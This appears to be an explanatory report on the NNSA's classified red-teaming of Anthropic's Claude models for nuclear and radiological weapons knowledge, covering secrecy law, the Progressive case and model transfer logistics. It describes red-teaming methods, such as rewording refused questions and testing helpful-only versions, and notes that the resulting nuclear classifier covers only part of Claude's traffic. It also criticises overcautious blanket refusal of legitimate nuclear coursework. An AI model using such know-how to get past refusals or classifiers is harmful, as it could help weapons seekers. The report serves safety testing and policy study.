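# Classified government testing of commercial AI models for nuclear and radiological knowledge

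## Nuclear secrecy, the NNSA and why a company could not do these tests alone

In classified testing of a commercial AI model, government experts working in a secure facility use secret knowledge to judge what the model can do. In the leading American example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, partnered in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, to learn whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from the models. The agency and the company then built an automated filter to detect dangerous nuclear conversations.

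AI companies test their own models for many other risks, and Anthropic could have hired physicists and tried to do the same here. But it says nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that a private company has trouble evaluating the risk alone. This understates the difficulty, because American law treats nuclear weapons knowledge unlike any other kind. The people best able to tell a right answer from a wrong one are not allowed to share that judgement with outsiders.

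### The NNSA and its laboratories

The NNSA is a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy. It says Congress established it in 2000, but in a fact sheet the NNSA (2024) traces its roots to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. It reports having more than 65,000 federal and contract employees, who design and maintain warheads, provide nuclear propulsion for the navy, and try to keep nuclear and radiological weapons from terrorists and hostile states.

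Much of the scientific expertise is at the three national security laboratories listed in the U.S. Code's *50 USC 2471*: Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in the 1990s, and the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Security* page describes how scientists have since assessed the condition of the stockpile using computer models and non-nuclear experiments. The laboratories therefore employ people who decide every day whether a piece of weapons physics is correct, and testing an AI model's nuclear knowledge requires those people.

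The agency's interest in chatbots comes from its other job, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the Department of Energy (2025) warned Congress that adversaries could use AI to lower the barriers to acquiring nuclear weapons and to conceal their efforts, though it also expected AI to improve American detection. For fiscal 2027, the department requested about $2.4 billion for nonproliferation, counterterrorism and emergency response, the programmes that include this work. According to the department's *AI* page, the NNSA leads the US government's testing of the most advanced AI models for nuclear and radiological risk.

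Nuclear and radiological weapons are very different. A nuclear weapon gets its explosive force from reactions in the nuclei of atoms. It needs special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium or enriched uranium, which is extremely hard to make. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in 1945 that getting the material had been harder than building the bomb. A radiological device, often called a dirty bomb, produces no nuclear explosion. It spreads radioactive material, perhaps with ordinary explosives, and does its damage through contamination and fear. It is easier to make, because hospitals and factories use radioactive material every day, but it could do far less harm. According to an older NNSA web page, the agency's teams prepare for stolen or misplaced radioactive material, a nuclear weapon that a state has lost control of, and an improvised nuclear device,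 which is a crude bomb that a group builds for itself.

### Two systems of secrecy

Scientists began keeping nuclear secrets before the government asked them to. The history *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard pressed colleagues from 1939 to withhold papers on nuclear fission. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work very well as a moderator, a substance that a reactor needs to control its neutrons. German scientists knew to measure the same property and could run the experiment, but they got the wrong result and had no one to correct them. They turned instead to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

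After the war Congress wrote this caution into law. An early draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found they could not separate the two, and the final Act controlled nearly everything under a new category called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, still in force, opened much more of the field to industry but barely changed the category's terms. Restricted Data now means "all data concerning (1) design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", and data on producing special nuclear material or using it to produce energy, except for whatever the government has declassified or moved to another category.

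The definition is broad, and information that fits it is Restricted Data from the moment someone produces it. Unlike an ordinary secret, it does not need an official to classify it, a doctrine known as "born secret" or "born classified". The current rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, soften the doctrine in practice. New information within the definition counts as secret until the head of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification rules on it. That official must consider, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know the information and whether it would help terrorists, and may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to.

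Most other American secrets are classified under a separate system based on presidential authority, set out in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under the order, unlike under the Atomic Energy Act, information is open until an authorised official classifies it. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The information must fall within a listed subject, such as military plans or weapons of mass destruction, and the government must own it, control it or have had a part in producing it. The official must also set a date or event for its release, normally within 25 years, although key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction are an exception. Restricted Data has no such date. Both systems use the levels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which makes them easy to confuse, but the order expressly leaves Restricted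 Data to the Atomic Energy Act.

For an AI company, the important difference is ownership, because the executive order generally doesn't cover a discovery that a private firm makes with its own money, while the Atomic Energy Act can. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* notes that a person could therefore originate Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it because they lack a security clearance. Under federal rules, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision under those rules came in 2001 and concerned a laser process for separating isotopes. Litigation is rarer still. The history records one lawsuit against a private party that refused to comply, the government's 1979 attempt to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article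 on the hydrogen bomb.

The Restricted Data rules cover radiological weapons less clearly. The U.S. Code defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy, and it defines atomic energy to include the energy of any "nuclear transformation", so it is arguable whether a dirty bomb qualifies. But the regulations presume six areas of information to be Restricted Data, including detailed designs of nuclear explosives, the critical steps in producing nuclear material and the features unique to military reactors, and none of the six concerns radiological devices. To protect knowledge about radiological threats, officials will often have to rely on the executive order or treat it as controlled unclassified information, which is government information that people may share only under set conditions.

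To see either kind of secret, a person needs a clearance, which is the government's finding that they are trustworthy enough to have access. The Department of Energy has its own clearances, called Q and L. Q is the older, full clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme at the time, added the more limited L under the 1954 Act. A clearance holder must also need the particular information for their work, a condition known as need to know.

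### What a test requires

Testing a model for dangerous knowledge has its own vocabulary. In red-teaming, experts try to make a system do what it should not, for instance by rewording a question that the model has just refused. What they ultimately want to estimate is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other sources available to them. A model that recites an encyclopaedia entry on fission gives almost none. Once a developer knows what a dangerous exchange looks like, it can build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories in the way that a spam filter sorts email. (Confusingly, government secrecy offices use the same word for a person trained to decide how to mark a document.)

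Red-teaming and measuring uplift both require someone who knows the right answers. Suppose an Anthropic employee with a physics degree but no clearance asks Claude a detailed question about weapons and gets a fluent answer. The answer may correctly describe something governments have guarded for decades, or it may be a plausible mixture of textbook physics and invention that would waste years of a bomb-maker's time. The employee cannot reliably tell which without secret knowledge. Counting how often the model answers, or judging how confident it sounds, does not help much, because a model can be confidently wrong.

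Hiring a former weapons designer would not solve the problem, because the regulations rule out the most useful help that person could give. Anyone with access to Restricted Data who comes across suspected Restricted Data in the open literature must not confirm or expand on its technical accuracy, because a comment can do more damage than the original publication did. The rule concerns published material and was not written with chatbots in mind, but the same reasoning applies to them. A retired designer who marked Claude's answers right or wrong for an uncleared employer would be providing confirmation of which answers were correct, which the German graphite researchers lacked.

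A company could instead have its physicists write an answer key from public sources. This is feasible for much of nuclear science, because the regulations presume that basic physics, civilian power reactors (excluding enrichment technology), the general effects of nuclear weapons and general descriptions of how nuclear material is produced are unclassified. A company can therefore check whether its model is a competent nuclear engineer, and it can do a fair amount of testing for radiological risk. The key is less useful for testing whether the model could help with a weapon, because it repeats the gaps and mistakes in public sources and omits the knowledge that would matter most to someone who had already read them all. If the physicists filled those gaps by their own reasoning, they might create Restricted Data on an ordinary company computer.

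The legal danger in this is easy to overstate. The Atomic Energy Act restricts passing Restricted Data to people without authority to receive it, but does not forbid generating it. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section, someone who communicates the data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage faces up to life imprisonment. Someone who only has reason to believe the data will be used that way faces up to ten years. The offence of acquiring Restricted Data also requires harmful intent. A safety team trying to keep its model from helping terrorists plainly lacks that intent, and prosecution under these provisions looks unlikely. But a separate offence, in the *Disclosure of Restricted Data* section, covers present and former government employees among others, which gives the retired weapons designer a good reason to decline the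 job. A company that suspects it has written down a nuclear secret also cannot freely circulate the document among its own engineers, let alone publish it so that other researchers can check the test.

A company could in principle get clearances for a handful of its AI researchers. Private firms have long held Restricted Data, and in 1955 the government set up an access permit programme so that industry could use it for civil nuclear power. Establishing a need to know would be harder, because the executive order ties it to a "lawful and authorized governmental function", and a firm's private check on its own product would be hard to describe that way without a government partner. Cleared employees would also be unable to explain their findings to the uncleared colleagues who train the model.

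A blunter option is to skip the measurement and have the model refuse anything that sounds nuclear. Anthropic objects that an overcautious model might refuse to help students with legitimate nuclear engineering coursework. Blanket refusal would also affect people in medicine, energy and arms control, because much of their work involves the same physics. And it would leave the developer unaware of what nuclear information the model contains, and so of what a user could get by bypassing the refusal.

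These difficulties may help explain why AI researchers paid less attention to nuclear risk than to biological risk. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, links the shortage of discussion to a perception that progress requires nuclear expertise and access to classified information. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the trade body of the leading AI companies, says it is inherently difficult to determine whether advanced models could substantially increase nuclear risks.

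Anthropic and the NNSA split the work according to what each may hold. From April 2024 the company supplied the model, and NNSA staff red-teamed it in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the tests that November, a month after President Biden had directed the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, the topics and technical details that mark a nuclear conversation as possibly dangerous, written at a classification level that the company's staff could read. Anthropic used the list to build a nuclear classifier, which it announced on 21 August 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier was already running on a limited share of Claude traffic.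 The company also promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it, and the forum published its own paper on nuclear security in January 2026. More developers would mean more models for the NNSA to examine. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, which describes an NNSA request for investment, lists among the agency's weaknesses an AI infrastructure too limited to evaluate models quickly for nuclear threats.

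## Deciding what has to be secret: the questions, the answers, the scores or the model

How Anthropic and the NNSA divide the work depends on which parts of a test are secret. They settled on keeping the test content (the questions, reference answers and threat information) secret and treating the model as an ordinary commercial product. Keeping the content secret lets the NNSA's experts use what they know. If everything that touches nuclear weapons knowledge had to stay in a secure facility, the model would have to stay there too, and Anthropic could not sell it.

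American nuclear secrecy law applies to facts, regardless of who or what writes them down, so a model's correct answer to a secret question is also secret.

### Six objects with different owners

A test like the NNSA's involves at least six objects. It starts with the model and the test content, and produces transcripts of the testers' questions and the model's replies, along with scores that summarise the model's performance. The NNSA's experts then use what they have seen to write the risk indicators, which Anthropic uses to build the nuclear classifier.

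| Object | Who owns it | Can officials lawfully classify it? | Who must see it for it to be useful | What secrecy costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic | Doubtful. The executive order does not normally reach it, but the Atomic Energy Act might | Customers, outside researchers, the company's engineers | The product itself, and most independent study of it |
| Test content | The government | Yes | Cleared testers | Outsiders cannot check whether the test is any good |
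| Transcripts | Probably the government, if its staff run the test on its computers | Yes, where a question or a correct answer is secret | Testers, and ideally the engineers who have to fix the model | The engineers cannot see the failures |
| Scores | Probably the government | Sometimes, if a score gives away a secret | The company's managers, policymakers, ideally the public | Nobody outside knows how the model did |
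| Risk indicators | The government | Yes, but it can write them so as to leave the secrets out | Anthropic's safeguards staff | No classifier, or one that rests on guesswork |
| Nuclear classifier | Probably Anthropic, which developed it with the NNSA | Probably not, if its builders used only shareable material | Anthropic's engineers, perhaps other developers | The company could not run it on ordinary traffic |

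Who owns the transcripts and scores depends partly on the agreement between the company and the agency, but by default they fairly clearly count as government information. The Code of Federal Regulations applies that term to anything the government owns, controls or produces, and to anything others produce for it. This includes a conversation that NNSA staff hold with Claude on an NNSA computer, even though Anthropic built the model.

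Deciding about the test content is fairly easy, since government experts wrote it and some of it comes directly from classified files. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 directed the NNSA to build facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, and the classified ones were expected to use Restricted Data and secret threat information. But a test made up of unclassified questions can also be classified. Under the regulations, two unclassified facts can make a classified statement when combined in a particular way, and a large collection of unclassified items can merit classification because of how its compiler selected or arranged them. Fifty questions that might each appear in a textbook could together show which problems weapons designers consider important.

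Transcripts are harder to classify because every page mixes the government's questions with the model's answers, and nobody knows in advance which answers will be correct. The regulations require anyone who produces a document that might contain Restricted Data to protect it at the highest level it could turn out to need. A trained reviewer must look at it before it leaves the group that produced it, or once the group has kept it for more than 180 days. If no existing guidance covers the subject, the document stays at Secret or above while the Department of Energy's Office of Classification decides, which can take 90 days. An unread transcript is therefore secret by default, including the pages where Claude's answers are wrong.

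An overall score, such as 40% of questions answered correctly, would reveal nothing about how a weapon works. Scores broken down by topic are more sensitive, because an adversary could use them to judge which of the model's answers to believe. The rules forbid cleared experts to confirm individual answers, and releasing a breakdown by topic would in effect confirm many of them at once.

The regulations prohibit officials from using Restricted Data status to prevent embarrassment, conceal errors or restrain competition, so a bad result is not secret merely because it would hurt the developer. Under the same regulations, when it is important to give the public as much as possible, the author should move the secret parts into a classified addendum. A test report could follow that pattern, with the finding made public and the evidence kept in the addendum.

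Secrecy tends to spread further than the rules require. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the deputy director of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence agency (unrelated to the NNSA), discussed the government's new voluntary programme for testing AI models but did not say which companies were taking part. The name of a participating company is not a weapons secret, and without it outsiders can't tell whether a given model has been tested under the programme.

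The risk indicators need a middle level of protection, because even a list that Anthropic's staff may read roughly shows what the government worries about. The Department of Energy has long had a similar problem with its classification guides, which tell reviewers which topics are secret. Even when a document that quotes those topics is unclassified, the regulations limit it to people with a need to know. Anthropic avoided training the classifier on secret examples by using the shareable list and synthetic prompts, which are test conversations written for the purpose. If the classifier had been trained on secret examples, someone might have been able to extract them, and Anthropic could hardly have run it on commercial servers.

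### Why the model can stay on sale

The case for this arrangement is that the government knew how nuclear weapons work decades before anyone trained a language model. It needed only to compare the answers from Anthropic's model with its own. The secret information can therefore stay with the government.

Testers can ask a commercial model secret questions by moving a copy of it into a classified facility. A copy of Claude 3 Sonnet went into a top secret environment in 2024, and Axios reported that Anthropic believed this was a first for a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced of its time. Asking a language model a question does not change its weights, the numbers that developers fix in training and that determine its answers. NNSA staff can therefore put a secret question to their copy without affecting the copies that serve customers, although the logs have to stay in the facility.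 If the NNSA trained its copy on classified documents, that copy would have to stay as well, but the commercial copies would still contain nothing from them.

Government computing already relies on the same distinction. The NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud system for Secret Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services, which did not make Amazon's ordinary cloud secret.

If the model stays unclassified, anyone with an account can still question it, and researchers can still publish what they find about its refusals and mistakes. They can study it only from the outside, since Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. Trying to classify the model would end this access and conflict with the executive order's ownership rule. It seems right to keep the test secret but let the public keep using the model, since the model is what could harm them.

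If the government holds all the secrets, though, it isn't obvious what the test could find. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a version of this objection. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Khlaaf calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and security theatre. On this view, a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to catch.

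Khlaaf is right that training on public text will not put a classified report into a model. But a model that explains published physics and points out a mistake in someone's calculation could save them months of work on a weapon without revealing anything classified, and a secret answer key is still the best way to tell whether that help is sound. A model might also work out a classified fact without seeing the documents that contain it, as people have done with nuclear secrets using public material. If a model can do this, Khlaaf's worry is replaced by a worse one, that a commercial product contains the secret.

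### When the model's answer is itself the secret

Suppose a tester asks Claude about an atomic weapon design detail that the government has kept secret for fifty years, and Claude, having read only public text, answers correctly. The statutory definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on the design of atomic weapons and makes no exception for data that originate outside the government. On a plain reading, Claude's answer would be Restricted Data as soon as it was generated, whether the question came from a tester or from a customer at home.

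Congress intended this strange arrangement. Alex Wellerstein, a historian at the Stevens Institute of Technology who has written a book on American nuclear secrecy, traces it to a 1946 bargain in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* (2022). Scientists had warned that an agency with power over atomic information would keep enlarging what it controlled. Congress therefore gave the category of Restricted Data its widest scope in the statute itself and allowed the new Atomic Energy Commission only to narrow it. As a result, an official reviewing a document identifies the Restricted Data already in it rather than declaring the document to be Restricted Data. In Wellerstein's example, a historian who independently came up with a weapon design would have to protect it under the Act and could go to jail for failing to do so.

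The regulations that implement the Act, Part 1045 of Title 10, create a further problem for an AI developer. They define information as facts, data or knowledge, as distinct from the medium that holds it, and classified matter as anything "in physical or electronic form" that contains or reveals classified information. A file of model weights is in electronic form, and if users can get a classified fact out of it whenever they ask, it is hard to argue that the file does not reveal that fact.

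The rules also apply outside the government, to any person, including a corporation, who generates matter that potentially contains Restricted Data. Anyone who possesses such matter and intends to release it to the public must first have the Department of Energy review it. Read literally, this rule would require a developer that suspects its next model contains weapons secrets to submit the model to the department before launch. There is no sign that the department reads the rule this way, and its drafters were surely thinking of reports and journal articles.

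One of several arguments against the literal reading is that a model is unlike an ordinary document. It generates answers rather than storing sentences that a reviewer can find and black out, and its wrong answers can sound as good as its right ones. If Claude described a component correctly once in twenty attempts, a user who could not tell which description was correct would have learned very little. A collection of every conceivable design would be useless to a bomb-maker for the same reason, even though it would include the right one. This argument gets weaker as models get more accurate, and it has no clear basis in the statute, which does not mention reliability.

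A Department of Energy rule allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to classify privately generated information, and requires the department to announce each decision in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy, reported that the department adopted this rule in 1998 after public interest groups criticised the idea of private Restricted Data. An AI company could argue that no output from its own servers is secret until one of these officials classifies it.

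That argument works for a new discovery but is less convincing for the case that matters most here, in which a model rediscovers something the government classified long ago. The department could reply that the fact is already Restricted Data, that the regulations distinguish facts from the medium in which they appear, and that it does not need a new signature each time someone rediscovers the same fact. The regulations do not settle the point. They presume that new information is secret until the Office of Classification rules on it, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that only two officials can classify what a private party produces.

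Under the regulations, an unauthorised disclosure does not declassify information, however widely it circulates, though a sufficiently credible disclosure will prompt the department to consider declassifying it. The statute *42 U.S.C. § 2162* directs the government to declassify whatever it can publish "without undue risk". The department could therefore declassify an old secret that a popular model kept revealing, but doing so would publicly confirm that the model's answers were correct.

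### The hydrogen bomb article

The nearest thing to a court ruling on these questions concerns a magazine article. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive* describing how a hydrogen bomb works. He had talked to scientists and read publicly available material. The magazine's managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to verify the technical accuracy, which is similar to what an AI company would like from the NNSA.

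The department replied that a significant part of the article was Secret Restricted Data. It offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued on 8 March under the Atomic Energy Act. The government argued that even public information could become dangerous when combined, and that the article set out certain concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together.

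The judge largely agreed. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that pieces of the article had appeared in scattered public sources, but found that it also contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public. Hans Bethe, a Manhattan Project physicist, had sworn the same for the government. Public sources suggested several possible designs, but none correctly described the type the United States used. Warren worried that the article would let a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think anyone could build one in a basement, since it takes large industry and many scientists.

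Warren reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe free speech, but that such infringements can eventually be put right, while wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war. When his proposal for mediation failed, he issued a preliminary injunction, which he believed was the first of its kind against a publication in American history.

Much of this reasoning also applies to language models. Warren stressed the author's skill in telling relevant information from irrelevant, asking the right questions and making the correct educated guesses. People pay for AI models to do the same with large amounts of public text. Warren's findings also suggest why an unchecked answer matters less than a checked one. The public already had several candidate designs in 1979. A model's unverified answer adds another candidate, but if a cleared expert marks it correct,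 it becomes something like Morland's article.

In June 1979 Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said in a talk recorded by MPR (1979), the Minnesota public radio network, that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had spent a week in public libraries and then published an article on thermonuclear weapons. Knoll's lawyers had entered the article as evidence in the appeal, but the injunction barred him from telling the audience whether the reporter had got it right.

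The appeals court never ruled. A newspaper called the Press Connection printed a letter containing much of the disputed material, the government dropped the case as moot, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, from the First Amendment centre at Middle Tennessee State University, and Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025). Wellerstein describes mootness as an excuse. The government had struggled to connect general drawings with any future harm, Morland's lawyers had shown persuasively that the article came from unclassified detective work, and officials had accidentally released a good deal of classified information during the proceedings. The appeals judges also appeared to be leaning towards the view that the born-secret provisions might be unconstitutional. Both explanations are probably true, since publication elsewhere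 made the injunction pointless and gave the government a way out of a case it might have lost.

Only a preliminary ruling by one district judge remains, and it does not bind other courts. The Supreme Court has never considered the doctrine. The ruling is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Warren found that some of the article's content was not public, so he did not need to decide whether the government could suppress an article assembled entirely from public facts. And because the case was about publishing, it gives little guidance on whether a company may possess Restricted Data that its own machine has produced.

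### From magazines to models

The government has classified private technology without opposition from its owners. In 2001, the Department of Energy classified only parts of SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium, in its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process*. Australian scientists had developed the process in 1992, according to *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* (Aftergood, 2007). An official told Secrecy News that the classification process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the decision. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had called SILEX the only case of its kind, but it printed a correction after the head of the Office of Classification recalled at least one other, also involving laser enrichment. Classification did not end commercial development of SILEX. FAS noted that the Nuclear Regulatory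 Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina.

SILEX shows that a technology can be partly secret and wholly commercial, but that precedent seems hard to apply to a language model. The owner of an enrichment plant can fence off the site and lock certain drawings in a safe, whereas a commercial model is available to anyone who signs up, and nobody knows how to remove the weights that hold one body of physics while leaving the rest intact.

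*AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson at Princeton, is the most direct attempt to apply the Atomic Energy Act to AI. They argue that a model which gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources, and that there is a high chance of liability. They add that filtering is extremely difficult with open weights, which anyone can download, so the model itself (or the part of it that holds the nuclear information) might be born secret. The developer of a closed model such as Claude can filter its outputs, and perhaps only those would be secret.

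This distinction is the best legal support available for keeping a model like Claude unclassified, and it gives the nuclear classifier a second use. Besides catching misuse, the classifier helps a developer argue that its model does not reveal the secrets it may contain. That argument is only as strong as the classifier. Anthropic's covered only a share of traffic in 2025, so it would offer little protection for a model that contained the knowledge to design a weapon. An open-weight model with the same knowledge would have no protection and could not be recalled.

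Zhang and Henderson also consider what a developer would have to know, since the lesser criminal offence requires only reason to believe that the data will be used to do harm. They point out that Warren more or less inferred this from the harmfulness of the article, and suggest that a court could do the same with an AI company, particularly one that has publicly warned that its models might become dangerous. If so, the law perversely favours developers that don't test, because careful testing gives a company more reason to believe that harm will follow. Testing jointly with the NNSA reduces this problem, since it would be awkward for the government to prosecute a company over a danger that the company had invited it to measure.

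Their estimate of liability seems too high. It relies on a single opinion that the government chose not to defend to the end. According to Wellerstein, the Energy Department and its predecessors have generally avoided testing the doctrine in court. They have used it to encourage journalists, academics and industry to cooperate voluntarily, and have relied on the Espionage Act to punish spies. In a 2021 review of Wellerstein's book, FAS called the classification of private information "constitutionally questionable" and noted that it had last happened twenty years earlier.

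The government also has a practical reason to hesitate before taking legal action. Mark and Scher, who study legal limits on AI regulation for two AI safety organisations, observe that prosecuting someone for disclosing Restricted Data may require the government to declassify evidence and so disclose more. Morland's account of the hydrogen bomb is now the one people find by default when they search, and Wellerstein thinks the attempt to suppress it helped to validate it. A lawsuit over a chatbot's answer would help to validate that answer too, and so might a sudden official request to withdraw a model after someone had posted a particular transcript.

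If the government did go to court, it might find it easier to block the release of a model than the publication of a magazine article. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects text that a person produces with a language model, since the person is using the model to express something, but they doubt that it protects the model's weights. To stop publication of research, the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage, the standard that Warren thought it had met in 1979. A licensing scheme for releasing models would have to meet a lower standard, as long as it had clear criteria, quick decisions and court review. No such scheme exists under the Atomic Energy Act, and Mark and Scher think that Congress would have to pass a new law to create one for AI.

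So the claim that only the test content is secret holds, but more as a description of policy than of law. It is sound while a model knows no more than the public literature, or while its correct guesses are too rare for anyone to rely on. Once a model can reliably produce Restricted Data, no provision of the statute clearly exempts it, and its protection comes from the developer's filter and the government's preference for quiet cooperation. Zhang and Henderson compare the danger point to an undergraduate physics student, because in 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from public information, and they say the government then classified the design. The best models are already well past undergraduate physics. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises born-secret questions, along with a process that smaller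 developers could use, since private conversations with officials may work only for a handful of large companies. That seems right, and it would be better to write the rules before testing identifies a model that needs them.

### Radiological knowledge

Most of these problems don't arise for radiological weapons, which the Atomic Energy Act may not cover. The regulations presume that information about medicine, or solely about public health and safety, is unclassified, and much of the relevant knowledge about radioactive contamination falls into those categories. If the Act does not cover dirty bombs, a model's accurate answer about them is not automatically secret, however dangerous it may be, and the executive order would not normally apply to it either. A developer can therefore say with some confidence that a model containing a great deal of knowledge about radiological devices is still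 unclassified.

The case for secret testing is weaker for radiological knowledge than for nuclear knowledge. When a model is tested for nuclear knowledge, the government can supply an answer key that nobody else is allowed to write. For radiological risk, health physicists and hospital safety officers could write most of the key from their own training. The government can mainly add threat information, such as intelligence on what particular groups have tried or where radioactive material is poorly guarded. Some of this is classified under the executive order, and other material is controlled less strictly. For example, the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008) prohibits people from spreading certain sensitive but unclassified information without authorisation.

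Keeping a radiological test secret stops outsiders from checking the questions or learning the results, just as it does with a nuclear test, but it protects less. It would make sense to run most radiological testing in the open, or at least among uncleared experts, and to keep the classified facility for questions that draw on threat information. Doing nuclear and radiological testing in the same secure room is simpler for the NNSA, but it hides much work that other scientists could have checked.

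## Getting a commercial model into a classified environment and keeping access to it

The NNSA's secret questions cannot leave its secure facilities, so a copy of Claude has to be installed inside them. Each new model Anthropic releases requires another transfer. Anthropic and the NNSA completed the first one in 2024. The arrangement is voluntary, so either side can end it. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the public record does not show whether the nuclear tests continued.

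### The steps of a transfer

No American law requires a developer to give its model to the NNSA, so the two sides must first agree on what the agency may do with the model, how long it may keep a copy and what it will tell the company afterwards. The weights of a leading model are very expensive to produce but fit on a few storage drives, and a developer that hands them over can no longer be sure who copies them. The agency takes a risk too, because it puts a large piece of software that it did not write and cannot fully inspect on a classified network. Anthropic and the NNSA have not published their agreement, so outsiders don't know how it handles either risk.

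The model then has to run somewhere that can receive secret questions. Testers must not send these over the internet to the commercial servers that ordinary customers use. According to Axios, Anthropic relied on its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, which runs a separate Top Secret cloud for the government. This probably made an agreement easier to reach, because the government already trusted Amazon with secrets, Anthropic already trusted it with Claude, and Amazon could let testers question the model without giving them the weights.

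A facility approved for Top Secret information needs separate approval to hold Restricted Data, the category that includes nuclear weapons data. Anthropic and Axios describe the 2024 environment only as Top Secret. If it lacked the separate approval, the testers would have had to leave out their most valuable questions. The cloud system the NNSA announced in June 2026 is approved for Restricted Data, but only up to the Secret level.

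Someone also has to choose which version of the model to send. Developers save copies, called snapshots, at different points in training. They often make a "helpful-only" version too, which lacks the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Testers need the helpful-only version to find out what the model knows, because refusals hide knowledge. A thorough test would also use the version on sale, with any filters the company runs around it, to find out what a customer could get.

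Testers need a security clearance, weapons expertise and some skill at getting good work out of a language model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests) reports that chemists got more help from the model the more expertise they had and the better they were at drawing answers out of it. In one biology trial, the company put an experienced language model user on every team. A weapons designer who rarely uses chatbots might get a poor answer and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Most of the Anthropic engineers who could get a better answer can't enter the room where the testing takes place.

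Everyone has to repeat the process for each new model, because it has new weights and nobody can assume that it knows only what the last one did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by early June it had also released Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The NNSA spent a year red-teaming the early models, which is too long for that release schedule.

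### What happened between 2024 and early 2026

Anthropic gives two dates for the start of its partnership with the NNSA. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, dates a formal partnership to February 2024. But *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, Anthropic's announcement of its nuclear classifier, puts the start in April, as does Axios. An Anthropic post about an event for national laboratory scientists also dates the work in a Top Secret environment to April 2024. The likeliest explanation is that the two sides signed an agreement in February and began testing in April, since the first model they tested, Claude 3 Sonnet, only came out in March.

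Sonnet was the middle of three sizes in the Claude 3 family, and Anthropic was already selling the larger and more capable Opus. The company has not explained why Sonnet was chosen. The choice may have depended on what Amazon could host. The NNSA then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under a pilot programme due to run until February 2025.

In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was continuing the evaluations with the NNSA after the pilot, and its system cards of November 2025 and February 2026 describe the partnership as current. The cards don't specify which models the agency had tested. The Opus 4.6 card repeats the paragraph on nuclear risk from the Opus 4.5 card almost word for word, so a reader can't tell whether the NNSA had examined Opus 4.6 before its release, or at all. Anthropic also states in that paragraph that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own, so if the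 NNSA did not test a particular model, quite possibly nobody with the right knowledge did.

President Biden tried to turn the pilot into a permanent service. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, he gave the Energy Department 120 days to "seek to develop" a capability for rapid, systematic testing of AI models for nuclear and radiological risk. The department was to act mainly through the NNSA, working closely with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The capability was to include secure facilities, automated evaluations that the NNSA would keep up to date, and an interface through which human experts could red-team a model.

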